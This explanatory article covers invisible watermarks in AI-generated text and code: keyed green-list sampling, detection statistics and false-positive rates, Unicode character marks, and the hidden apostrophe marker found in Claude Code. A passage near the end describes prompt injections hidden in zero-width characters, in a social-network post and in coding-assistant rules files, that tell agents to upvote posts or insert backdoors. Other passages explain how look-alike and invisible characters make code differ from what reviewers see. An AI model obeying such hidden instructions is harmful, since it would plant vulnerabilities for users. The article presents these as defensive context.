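# Invisible watermarks in AI-generated text and code: how they are built, tested and argued over

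## What an invisible watermark is and what it has to do

An invisible watermark is a signal that an AI system places in the text or code it produces. Readers do not notice it, but someone with the right key or tool can detect it later and learn something about where the text came from. Suppose a developer asks an AI coding tool for a function that merges duplicate customer records. The tool returns thirty lines with a comment above each step, and the developer adds them to the company's codebase under their own name. A year later, an auditor asks whether a model wrote the function. Running it would not answer the question, because it works the same either way, and the developer may not remember. But if the tool watermarked its output, some evidence may survive in the wording of the comments and the names of the variables.

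### How a language model writes

The evidence can sit there because a language model writes by repeated random draws. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more; the machine-learning author Raschka, in *How Claude Watermarks AI-Generated Text*, gives about 250,000 for recent models. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

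pₖ = exp(sₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / T)

Here sₖ is the score of token k, pₖ is its probability, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this until it draws a token that means "end".

Two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature changes these to 88% and 12%, and doubling it changes them to 62% and 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, leaving no randomness in the choice. A watermark that relies on the random draw therefore needs a temperature above zero. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes his scheme as one for models that run at a nonzero temperature. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated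 Content* lists six older Claude models whose output may not reliably carry the mark if someone changes the temperature or the related settings that discard unlikely tokens before the draw.

How much room a draw offers a watermark depends on its entropy, which measures how open the choice is. In bits, entropy is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. For the word after "The weather today is cold and", Raschka gives illustrative odds of 50% for "gray", 30% for "overcast", 15% for "gloomy" and 5% for "cloudy", which comes to about 1.65 bits. After "2 + 2 =", "4" has almost all the probability. If it has 99.9% and one other token has the rest, the entropy is about 0.011 bits, so about 145 such positions together have as much entropy as the single choice about the weather. Context can change which token is nearly certain without making the choice more open. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives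 the example of a discussion of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the right token is "5".

Entropy adds up over a passage. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) defines the empirical entropy of a text as minus the logarithm of its probability, which is roughly the number of random bits the software used to generate it. Raschka's short weather report has seven places where either of two words would fit ("cup" or "mug", "quiet" or "still"), so it has 128 possible versions, or seven bits of entropy if all are equally likely.

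Kirchenbauer and colleagues identified two problems with watermarking low-entropy text, where the next token is highly predictable. A person and a model will often write the same thing, so it is impossible to tell from the words which of them wrote it. Forcing in a different token to carry the watermark also damages the text. One of their two examples is the opening of a loop that sums an array. Code is often much more predictable than prose.

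### What the key does

A key is a secret number. In a typical scheme, the software combines the key with the last few tokens (four words, in Raschka's account of Claude's watermark) to compute values that look random to anyone without the key. These values then determine the next token or make some tokens more likely to be chosen. Someone with the key can later recompute the values from the text and check whether the words agree with them more often than they would by chance. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, stresses that this test requires only the tokens and the key, so an auditor would not need the developer's prompt or access to the model.

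The test provides stronger evidence when the text is longer. *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained*, by the media company Every, uses the example of a paragraph with eight swappable words. Seven match the key in the marked version, and four match in an unmarked one. If each word has an even chance of matching by accident, about 3.5% of unmarked paragraphs will have seven or more matches, so seven matches are weak evidence of a watermark. With eighty swappable words, the same proportion is seventy matches, and fewer than one in 600 billion unmarked texts would have that many.

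When a watermark uses a single secret key, only the provider can test for it, though it can let others run the test through a service. Some schemes instead use two keys, so that the provider marks text with a secret key and anyone can verify it with a public one.

### Four ways to learn that text came from a model

A keyed pattern of word choices is one of four kinds of evidence people use, and the differences between them cause a lot of confusion.

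| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Who can read it | After copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level mark | Invisible or look-alike characters in the text | Anyone who inspects the raw characters | Often lost, depending on the software |
| Statistical watermark | A pattern in which tokens the software drew | The holder of the key, or users of the holder's detector | Stays, because the words carry it |
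| Provenance metadata | A signed record of origin attached to a file | Anyone with a compatible reader | Lost |
| Stylistic classifier | No planted signal; habits typical of AI writing | Anyone who runs the classifier | Stays, because the habits are in the words |

Readers can't see character-level marks on the screen, but some language models can detect them. In *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) used ten such methods to hide a message in filler text, then asked six language models whether each text contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for all ten, and for the unmarked original. One unmarked text is too few to show how often the models would raise a false alarm, but the result suggests that these methods no longer hide a watermark from a reader with a good model. Reformatting also often strips invisible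 characters, as Every notes. Look-alike letters should survive better, because pasting software doesn't normally remove visible letters.

A statistical watermark stays with the words when they are copied, but people need access to a test to detect it. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reported in November 2026 that most people had no way to test for Claude's. Each key also detects only one provider's mark. If the developer's function came from another company's tool, a test with Anthropic's key would find nothing, but that would not show that a person wrote it. According to Anthropic, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it cannot show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

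Provenance metadata is a record attached openly to a file. Anthropic attaches a signed note of this kind to images and other supported files under C2PA, an open standard that some cameras and photo editors also use. This works well for a finished image file, but the developer's function was only some lines added to an existing file, so it had no file of its own to carry the record.

Classifiers such as Pangram and GPTZero need no cooperation from the model's maker. They look for habits common in AI writing. Anthropic mentions two, frequent use of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and overuse of the word "quietly". For now, Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect their students of using AI to Pangram, partly because Google has tightly restricted who can test for its watermark. But a classifier measures how closely a text resembles AI writing, and a person's writing can resemble it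 too. Its error rate has to be estimated from past texts, whereas the builder of a keyed test can calculate the rate from probability theory, at least for text unrelated to the key.

### What a builder trades against what

A detector should find a statistical watermark when it is present and rarely flag unmarked text. The watermark should not make the writing worse, should survive editing, and should be impossible for outsiders to forge. It may also need to carry a message. No scheme maximizes all six properties at once.

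A detector computes a score and reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. With the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use as their example, the chance of a false positive is about 3 in 100,000, so a company that scanned a million functions written by people would expect to wrongly flag about thirty. Raising the threshold would reduce that number, but the detector would then miss more of the marked functions, especially short ones. The calculation assumes that the human author's words are independent of the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, warn that this assumption weakens as people read and absorb more watermarked text.

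Pushing harder on the choice of tokens makes a watermark easier to detect, but pushing too hard harms the writing. Researchers have two standards for a watermark that avoids this harm. A distortion-free watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged when averaged over keys, so a single response is no more likely to contain an odd word than it was before. Undetectability is stricter and requires that nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with any feasible amount of computation, even after many queries. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classifies several well-known schemes, including Aaronson's and the one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, as detectable in this sense, though a scheme can fail this stricter standard and still be invisible to ordinary readers.

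The conflict between surviving edits and resisting forgery is less obvious. If someone changes one line of the marked function so that it deletes customer records instead of merging them, a robust mark survives. The detector then links the destructive version to the AI tool, which never produced it. A conventional digital signature would fail after any change, which prevents this kind of spoofing, but renaming one variable would also erase the evidence that the code came from the tool.

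Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict by defining what counts as "close" to a model's output and requiring that a text pass the test if and only if it is close to something the model wrote. The altered function would still pass, so they also make the original passage recoverable, which would let the auditor see what somebody had changed. Their construction is the first to combine these guarantees with undetectability. However, it covers only the substitution of one symbol for another, and programmers routinely insert and delete lines.

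Publishing the verification key has another drawback. It lets anyone check a text, so a person who wants to remove the watermark can test each edit until the detector no longer finds it.

### Zero-bit marks, multi-bit marks and steganography

The simplest watermark, called zero-bit, carries no message. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains the name by counting the detector's possible outcomes. An N-bit message has 2ᴺ possible values, and the detector needs one more outcome for "no mark", so a zero-bit watermark has 2⁰ + 1 = 2 outcomes, marked and unmarked. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message. In the protocol of *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023), the provider embeds details such as a timestamp, a location or a user ID, which could help trace a harmful text to an account.

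Encoding a message in a watermark uses up text that could have helped detection. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) describes schemes that divide the text into blocks and put one bit in each. Spreading a 32-bit user number over a 200-token function would leave about six tokens for each bit, and many of those tokens would be forced. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) compared several multi-bit schemes at a 1% false-positive rate. In all of them, the detector caught a smaller share of marked texts as the message grew.

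Anthropic says that Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation. Aaronson commented under his post that such a mark could include the model's name and perhaps a few more bits. Even a zero-bit mark can reveal extra information if the provider uses more than one key. Brian Slesinsky, a commenter on the same post, pointed out that a provider who changes keys from time to time could tell roughly when a text was written from which key fits. A provider who gave each customer a separate key could identify the customer in the same way. So whether a mark can identify anyone depends on how the provider manages its keys as well as on the number of bits in the message.

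In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the blogger Gruber (2026) calls marking by word choice "a form of steganography", the practice of hiding information in something that looks ordinary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, by Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), explains that steganography conceals the existence of a message, unlike cryptography, which conceals its content. The survey's standard example is two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The letters must look innocent, and a shared key lets each prisoner extract the plan.

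Gruber's phrase accurately describes the technique. Lin and colleagues show how to turn a steganographic scheme into a zero-bit watermark, a hidden signal that conveys only its own presence. The software embeds the same fixed message, the digit 1, in every block of the output, and the detector reports a mark if any block decodes. But a provider can publicly announce that it marks its text, while the prisoners' scheme fails once the warden suspects it. The prisoners also don't need to worry about false positives, since each knows which letters come from the other, whereas a watermark detector has to work on text from strangers, most of whom may never have used the model.

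## Hiding marks in characters, and how they turned up in a coding tool

A mark can also be hidden in a text's characters without changing any words. Unicode, the standard computers use to represent writing, gives each character a number called a code point. The ordinary space is U+0020, and the Latin letter "a" is U+0061. Unicode covers most of the world's scripts and many typographic details, so it includes many characters that look alike on screen and some that are invisible. Software can replace a character with a lookalike, or insert an invisible one, without changing how the page looks.

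Zero-width characters can hide the most data. They take up no space on the screen, though some have everyday uses, such as controlling how neighboring letters join in Persian. If one of them stands for 0 and another for 1, a program can hide a message of any length between two letters. Look-alike letters hold less, about one bit for each letter that has a double. The Latin "a", for example, looks like the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430). Punctuation marks and spaces have doubles too. Trailing whitespace needs no unusual characters. A space at the end of a line means 1 and no space means 0, so a thirty-line function can hold thirty bits.

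None of these methods depends on entropy, which makes them appealing for code. Even the most predictable loop has line endings, and its comments have spaces. Software can also add the mark after the model finishes writing, without changing how the model samples tokens.

### Four bits in one comment

Suppose the maker of a coding tool numbers its models and wants each comment to carry the number of the model that wrote it. Model 11 writes this comment:

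`# keep the newest record`

The number 11 is 1011 in binary, and the comment has four spaces, one for each digit. The tool uses an ordinary space for each 0 and a no-break space (U+00A0) for each 1. A no-break space looks the same but stops a line from wrapping there.

| Position of the space | Code point | Bytes in the file | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "#" | U+00A0 | c2 a0 | 1 |
| After "keep" | U+0020 | 20 | 0 |
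| After "the" | U+00A0 | c2 a0 | 1 |
| After "newest" | U+00A0 | c2 a0 | 1 |

To read the mark, a program lists the code points of the spaces, turns them back into 1011 and gets 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. The mark adds three bytes to the file but doesn't change how the function runs, because the programming language ignores comments. An unmarked comment reads as 0000, so the maker can't give any model the number 0.

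One short comment can carry the whole number. But anyone can erase the mark by replacing every no-break space with an ordinary one, or forge it by copying the comment into other code. Encrypting the number would hide its meaning but wouldn't prevent erasure or forgery.

### The apostrophe in Claude Code

In June 2026, developers found a mark of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the developer's computer and can read files and execute commands there. The mark was in the requests that the program sent to the model, not in the code the model wrote.

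A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, exposed the feature first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. Thereallo took apart version 2.1.196 of Claude Code and described the details in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, a block of instructions and background facts that users rarely see. It includes the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The program could change the apostrophe and the date separators in that line.

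Whether it did so depended first on ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the setting that controls where Claude Code sends its requests. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic's documentation recommends this setting to companies that route requests through a gateway, an intermediate server for managing budgets, logins and audit records. If the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic's official address, the check stopped there and the program wrote the ordinary sentence, even on a computer set to Shanghai time. Otherwise, the program chose which apostrophe to use by comparing the gateway's hostname with a list of domains and searching the hostname for keywords associated with Chinese AI labs.

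| Gateway's hostname | Character in "Today's" | Code point | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches neither list | Apostrophe | U+0027 | 27 |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark | U+2019 | e2 80 99 |
| Contains a lab keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe | U+02BC | ca bc |
| Matches both | Modifier letter prime | U+02B9 | ca b9 |

The separator was a slash if the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, and a hyphen otherwise. Four apostrophes and two separators make eight combinations, or three bits. A gateway at baidu.com, used from a computer on Shanghai time, would have produced a right single quotation mark and slashes. The domain moonshot.ai is on the list and also contains the keyword "moonshot", so it would have produced the prime.

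The domain list had about 147 entries, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, including Chinese companies and services that resell access to Claude. One entry was simply "cn", and because the code also matched subdomains, every address ending in .cn matched. Anthropic disguised both lists by combining each byte with the number 91 using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. The XOR step turns "cn" into "85". Anthropic then encoded the result in base64, which represents arbitrary bytes as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. The disguise keeps a plain text search of the program for "deepseek" from finding the lists, but anyone who finds the decoding function can recover them.

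Most users connected directly to Anthropic, so they never sent a marked request. Many gateway users would not have sent one either. For example, a request sent from New York through a company gateway with an unlisted address went through all the checks but kept the ordinary apostrophe and hyphens. The mark's three bits sort gateways into categories and can't identify a person, though Thereallo's extract shows that the same block of context could include the user's email address in plain text.

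Agentpedia reports that the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the finding in three versions, and Schmalbach reproduced the different forms of the sentence on his own machine. This evidence covers only the program on the developer's computer. Penligent considers it a reasonable inference from the design that Anthropic's servers read the marks, but no public server code or logs confirm it.

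Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, explained the marker in a post on X quoted by The Decoder. He called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. He wrote that the team had since added stronger protections and had meant to remove the marker for some time. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes labs getting around this through commercial services that resell access. Shihipar's explanation fits the lists, which name both labs and resellers.

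Shihipar said that the next day's release would remove the marker completely. Agentpedia identifies that release as version 2.1.197, which came out early on July 1, and notes that its public list of changes does not mention the removal. The notes for the following version, Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, released the same day, do not mention it either, although they list more than thirty changes, including one as small as how a double-click selects a web address. The notes for version 2.1.91, the April release to which LegitMichel777 traced the code, had not announced the marker. Tu (2026) observed in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码，官方回应* that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the check quiet.

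Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious but argued that Anthropic could have used an openly documented data field, and that hiding the result in punctuation lost it some developers' trust. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, one commenter replied that a dishonest gateway operator could delete such a field or fill it with normal values. The operator handles every request before Anthropic does and is more likely to miss an odd apostrophe. The apostrophe reaches Anthropic only if the gateway forwards the request to Claude. If a developer uses Claude Code with DeepSeek's own model, the marked sentence goes to DeepSeek.

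The marker was also easy to evade by renaming the gateway or changing the computer's clock setting, so Thereallo expected it to catch mostly ordinary developers with unusual setups. Another commenter on Hacker News thought this underrated the work involved, because a lab that wants to avoid every such trick has to reverse-engineer each new version before any of its staff install it, and one researcher who updates too early could expose the lab. This is a good argument for a series of changing marks, but a weaker one for a single mark that stayed in the program for about three months and that anyone could avoid once the list was public.

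### Odd spaces in ChatGPT's answers

Claude Code's program showed that the marks were deliberate, so the dispute was about motives and disclosure. Outsiders have no such code to read when unusual characters turn up in a model's answers. In April 2025 Rumi, an education software company, reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were putting special characters into longer answers, chiefly the narrow no-break space (U+202F), and suggested that they might be a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were not a watermark but a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for answers that score well.

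Outsiders can't inspect that training, but the explanation is plausible. Typographers use the narrow no-break space between a number and its unit, and French printers put it before some punctuation marks. A model can learn this habit from well-typeset text, and training can unintentionally strengthen it. Rumi had shown only that the characters were there. Evidence of a deliberate mark would be a pattern in the spaces, such as the same bits recurring in different answers or positions that follow a rule.

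An accidental character can still hint at where a text came from, as a favorite phrase can. But it is weak evidence against a student, because the same space character can come from a word processor or a web page.

### What such characters do to source code

A stray character is harmless in an essay, but in source code it can make a program differ from what a reviewer sees, because the compiler processes the code points and the reviewer sees only the shapes on the screen. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's standard on the subject, collects examples.

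In one example, a C comment reading "Check preconditions" is followed on the next line by a test that stops the function if it has received a null pointer. Many editors display the line separator U+2028 as a new line, but C does not treat it as a line break. If that character separates the two lines, the compiler ignores the test as part of the comment, while a reviewer sees a working safety check.

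Look-alike letters cause a different failure. A C function in the standard appears to fill a table of numbers with zeros, using one loop for the rows and another inside it for the columns. Both loops seem to use the variable i, but the inner one uses the Cyrillic letter "і". The instruction inside it uses the Latin i, the row number, for both row and column, so the function clears only the diagonal. Invisible characters that control writing direction can reverse what a reader sees. In Rust, right-to-left marks around the operator `<<` make it look like `>>`, so a left shift looks like a right shift.

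Hidden marks can break text comparisons even without an attacker. If a marking tool put a no-break space inside the string "New York", a comparison with the same name typed by a customer would fail, and a function that merges duplicate records would keep both. Leroy and Davis advise against having programming languages silently convert string contents to a standard form, so a compiler that follows their advice would not repair this.

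Cleaning up a file can also damage it. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. The standard describes a program with two counters whose names differ only in this way, one for the lines in a document and one for the total. The program works if the language treats the names as different, but if it treats them as the same, the program reports a total of zero and doubles the count for each document. A tool that converted every "é" in the file to one form would cause the same errors.

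Invisible characters are also a hazard for AI agents, because language models can read text that people can't see. In *Zero-Width Steganography*, Alesi reports finding a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a message hidden in zero-width characters that told any agent reading it to upvote the post and follow its author. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a more serious attack on codebases, which hides instructions in rules files, the files that hold a project's standing directions for coding assistants. The hidden text tells the assistant to put backdoors or other vulnerabilities into the code it writes, and the files spread through open-source projects. This is a good reason for security tools to treat every invisible character as suspect, including one that a model's maker added as an honest label.

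### How editors and compilers catch them

Leroy and Davis assign defenses to languages, editors and checking tools. A language should recognize the same line endings as editors do, or reject any it doesn't recognize, even inside comments. An editor should keep each piece of code in its proper place on the line, so that Hebrew or Arabic text inside a string can't rearrange the code around it. It should also be able to show invisible characters. Notepad shows a zero-width non-joiner as a thin bar, and Visual Studio Code outlines characters that carry a variation selector, an invisible code that changes a character's shape.

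Look-alikes need a different approach, because each letter is legitimate by itself. A tool should warn when two different names in the same program look the same, as the Rust compiler does across a whole crate, Rust's unit of compilation. Highlighting every Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one would give Russian programmers so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. Checking each part of a name for mixed alphabets also helps, but it misses a name written entirely in Cyrillic letters that imitates a Latin one, such as "іѕѕрасе" for the standard function isspace.

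Simpler tools deal with whitespace. ESLint, a widely used checker for JavaScript, has a rule that reports irregular spaces. By default the rule checks comments but skips strings, so it would catch the four-bit comment. The version-control program Git can flag trailing spaces in a change, and many automatic formatters delete them.

These checks would probably have missed the marker in Claude Code. In Thereallo's cleaned-up version of the program, the special apostrophes appear as escape codes such as `\u2019`, which are made of ordinary characters. The program produced the real apostrophes only when it assembled a request, so finding them meant capturing the request and looking at its bytes. Agentpedia gives a command that prints the date line in hexadecimal, so readers can compare it with the four byte sequences in the table.

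### Where a character mark can work

Character marks suit text that passes unaltered from the party that adds the mark to the party that reads it, handled only by people who have no reason to check for one. A commenter on Hacker News recalled that player organizations in the online game EVE put patterns of look-alike letters and zero-width spaces into their forum posts to trace leaks. If each member sees a slightly different version, a member who copies the post to a rival also copies the mark that identifies them. Retyping the text would remove the mark, but a leaker has to know to do that.

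Anthropic wrote the marked sentence and could read it on arrival, but the mark was unlikely to stay secret because the sentence passed through other people's gateways and anyone could reverse-engineer the program. A few months of secrecy may have been enough, since another commenter suggested that the aim was a snapshot of which resellers were active.

Hidden characters are much more likely to be found or removed in code written by a model, which passes through editors, formatters and reviewers. Some of the language models that now read code can also spot them. Removing the mark takes one search-and-replace and doesn't affect the code's quality, so a missing mark is no evidence of who wrote the code. Finding one is only slightly better evidence, because anyone can paste it in. The mark could still label the work of developers who don't want to remove it, but a visible comment naming the tool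 would do the same job without the risk of breaking anything.

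## Marking text with a secret list of favoured words, and testing for the mark

A watermark made from the choice of words survives the clean-up that removes odd characters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple way to make one in January 2023. Before choosing each token, the software uses the key to divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens, which it makes more likely, and "red" tokens, which it does not. A detector with the same key later counts the green tokens. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a watermark from Meta, describes this as one of two approaches that appeared at about the same time after ChatGPT's release. The other is Aaronson's, which leaves word probabilities unchanged on average. Many later designs build on one or the other.

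### How the software favors green words

The provider chooses three settings in advance: h, the number of preceding tokens to use; γ (gamma), the green share of the vocabulary; and δ (delta), the size of the push. The software then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software feeds the key and the last h tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
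3. That number starts a random number generator, which puts a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list.
4. The software adds δ to the score of every green token.
5. Softmax turns the altered scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token.

The preceding tokens are different at the next position, so the list is too. "Overcast" may be green after "cold and" but red after "damp and", so no word gets an advantage throughout the text.

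Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2, before softmax rescales the weights to add up to one. In the earlier weather example, "overcast" had a probability of 30%. If it is green and the other three words are red, its probability rises to 76%, and that of "gray" falls from 50% to 17%. After "2 + 2 =", "4" still has a probability of 99.3% even if it is red and its only rival is green. The method therefore has a large effect where several words would do and almost none where only one is right. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens outright. It is easier to analyze, but it would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

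A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but the wording less natural. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested detection on news-style passages of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With a quarter of the vocabulary green, their detector found 73% of marked passages when δ was 1, 99.4% when it was 2, and all of them when it was 5.

Choosing γ is less straightforward. A short green list makes each green token stronger evidence, because unmarked text hits the list less often. But it also leaves more positions where no suitable word is green, so the software either misses a chance to mark the text or pushes the model toward a worse word. In these experiments, no other list size made the mark stronger than a list of 10% of the vocabulary did without making the text less fluent.

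A larger h (the number of preceding tokens that determine each list) makes the lists harder to discover but the mark easier to damage by editing. When h is 1, an outsider can work out the lists by submitting texts to the detector and noting which words score well after each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering every list would take about 2.5 billion tokens when h is 1 and 125 trillion when h is 2. However, each edited token also changes the lists the detector uses for the next h tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest an h of 2 or 3 for this simple kind of hashing. Other hashing rules tolerate edits better at larger values of h, but *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the more robust ones made the model's output less varied.

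### Counting green tokens

Suppose an auditor tests a text whose author had no access to the key. Each token then has a probability γ of being green, like the toss of a biased coin. A single toss has a mean of γ and a variance of γ(1 − γ). If the tosses are independent, means and variances both add up, so the number of green tokens among T has a mean of γT and a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). The detector subtracts the mean from the actual count G and divides by the standard deviation:

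z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, the auditor expects 50 green tokens in an unmarked file of 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.12. A file with 78 green tokens has 28 more than expected, so its z-score is about 4.57. Under the bell curve, the chance of a score at least that high in unmarked text is about 2 in a million.

The bell curve only approximates a count of coin tosses, and it is least accurate far out in the tail, where watermark thresholds lie. For the same file, the exact binomial formula gives about 9 in a million, which is still tiny but nearly four times the bell-curve figure. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, recommend the exact formula for this reason, especially for short texts.

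If the share of green tokens stays at 39%, as in this file, z grows with the square root of the length, so four times as much text doubles the score. A 50-token snippet would reach only 2.29, a score that about one in ninety unmarked snippets would also reach. It takes about 154 tokens to reach a z of 4. Adding text written by a person lowers the score, because that text brings in only as many green tokens as the formula expects, so the excess stays at 28 while the standard deviation keeps growing.

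| Tokens tested | z if all of them carry the mark | z if 200 carry it and a person wrote the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| 400 | 6.47 | 3.23 |
| 800 | 9.14 | 2.29 |
| 2,000 | 14.46 | 1.45 |

Sander and colleagues measured this dilution with their own watermark, which uses a different score but adds it up over the text in the same way. They placed 400 marked tokens inside Wikipedia text. Once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, a test of the whole text no longer found the mark, even at a lenient 1% false-positive rate. A search through windows of different sizes still found it among 12,000 tokens. However, each extra window adds another chance of a false match, so the threshold for detection has to be stricter in every window. When they cut the 400 tokens into five pieces and scattered them through an 8,000-token document, the search failed because the pieces were too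 short to meet that stricter threshold.

An auditor who already knows which thirty lines are in question should therefore test only those lines. Trying many stretches of the file and reporting the best score is effectively a search, so it needs the same correction.

### Why a repeated phrase counts only once

The formula assumes independent tosses, and repeated text breaks that assumption. The same key and preceding tokens always give the same green list, so if "Obama" is green after "Barack" once, it is green every time.

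If a person writes a 200-token configuration file in which one pair of tokens occurs 40 times, and the second token of that pair is green, the repeats alone add 40 green tokens. If a quarter of the other 160 tokens are also green by chance, the total is 80, z is 4.9, and the detector wrongly reports a watermark. If the detector counts the pair only once, it finds 41 green tokens among 161, and z drops to 0.14.

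Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended counting repeats only once in their original paper, and larger tests later showed how much this matters. According to Fernandez and colleagues, earlier work had checked false positives on only about 500 unmarked texts. That is too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000, or one false alarm in about 33,000 texts. Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests for each setting, using 100,000 Wikipedia passages and ten keys, and the z-test gave many more false positives than the formula predicted. One unmarked passage about a genus of insects contained a list with repeated line breaks and bullets, and its score had a supposed probability of 10⁻²¹. Using the exact binomial formula narrowed the gap between the predicted and measured rates. Counting each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once then closed the gap whenever the list depended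 on at least one preceding token.

Continuous prose has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives examples of repeated phrases from classic literature and finds that repetition in human writing raises the false-positive rate. The size of the effect depends on the language and on what the detector counts. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a watermark that scores bytes instead of tokens. At a threshold that should flag 0.003% of unmarked passages, its detector flagged 0.48% of Chinese ones when it counted every repeat, about 150 times the intended rate. When it counted repeats only once, it flagged none in 7,500 tests. Source code is also repetitive, for example in its closing brackets and import lines, so a detector for code needs this correction at least as much.

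### Turning a score into a decision

A threshold of about 3.72 gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a company that tests 50,000 unmarked files should expect about five false alarms and has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one.

If even one false accusation would be serious, the company can limit the chance of any false alarm across the batch, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) does this for conferences that test many reviews at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 50,000 files, each file may have a false-positive rate of one in a million, which requires a z of about 4.75. The file with 78 green tokens would no longer be flagged, although its score of 4.57 looked overwhelming when it was the only file tested.

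Running several tests on one file raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing many files does. An auditor may need several tests because the provider used several keys, or because the auditor doesn't know which model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) the detector should use. Six independent tests with a 1% false-positive rate each would together flag 5.9% of unmarked texts. When Wang and Li tried six tokenizers on each text without a correction, the overall false-positive rate was close to that of independent tests.

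The problem becomes severe if each customer has a separate key. A provider that tests the keys of 100,000 customers, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, will wrongly match an unmarked file to about ten customers on average. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that its bound on false positives rises with the number of keys and falls with the length of the text. It proposes reserving some tokens for a common mark that shows only whether the text is watermarked. The false-positive rate of the test for this common mark doesn't depend on the number of customers, but fewer tokens remain for identifying the customer.

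The chance that a flagged file is marked depends partly on how common marked files are, so even an accurate false-positive rate is not enough to calculate it. Suppose the company's 50,000 unmarked files sit alongside 500 marked ones, and the detector finds half of the marked files. It flags 250 marked files and about five unmarked ones, so a flagged file has a 98% chance of being marked. If there are only ten marked files, the same detector at the same threshold flags about five of each, and the chance falls to 50%.

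With a looser test, the reliability of a flag depends more on how much of the text comes from AI. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) considers a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of the essays come from AI, a flag is right 95% of the time. If only 1% do, it is right 16% of the time. An auditor with one suspicious file rarely knows the relevant proportion, but can at least ask how many of the company's developers were using the tool when the file was written.

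### When the real rate differs from the advertised one

All these calculations assume that the false-positive rate is correct. Measurements from 2026 suggest that it can be accurate for ordinary prose but badly wrong for other material, including code. The largest set of measurements across different schemes is in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* by Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested each scheme under 1,000 keys. They included OpenAI's textGrain, which they rebuilt from its technical report, and Google's SynthID, which Anthropic adapted for Claude.

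| Measured by | Watermark and unmarked text | Advertised rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | ByteMark, five collections in English, Chinese and German | 2.28% | 1.9% to 2.4% |
| Sander and colleagues | TextSeal, one million Wikipedia passages | Various | Never above the advertised rate |
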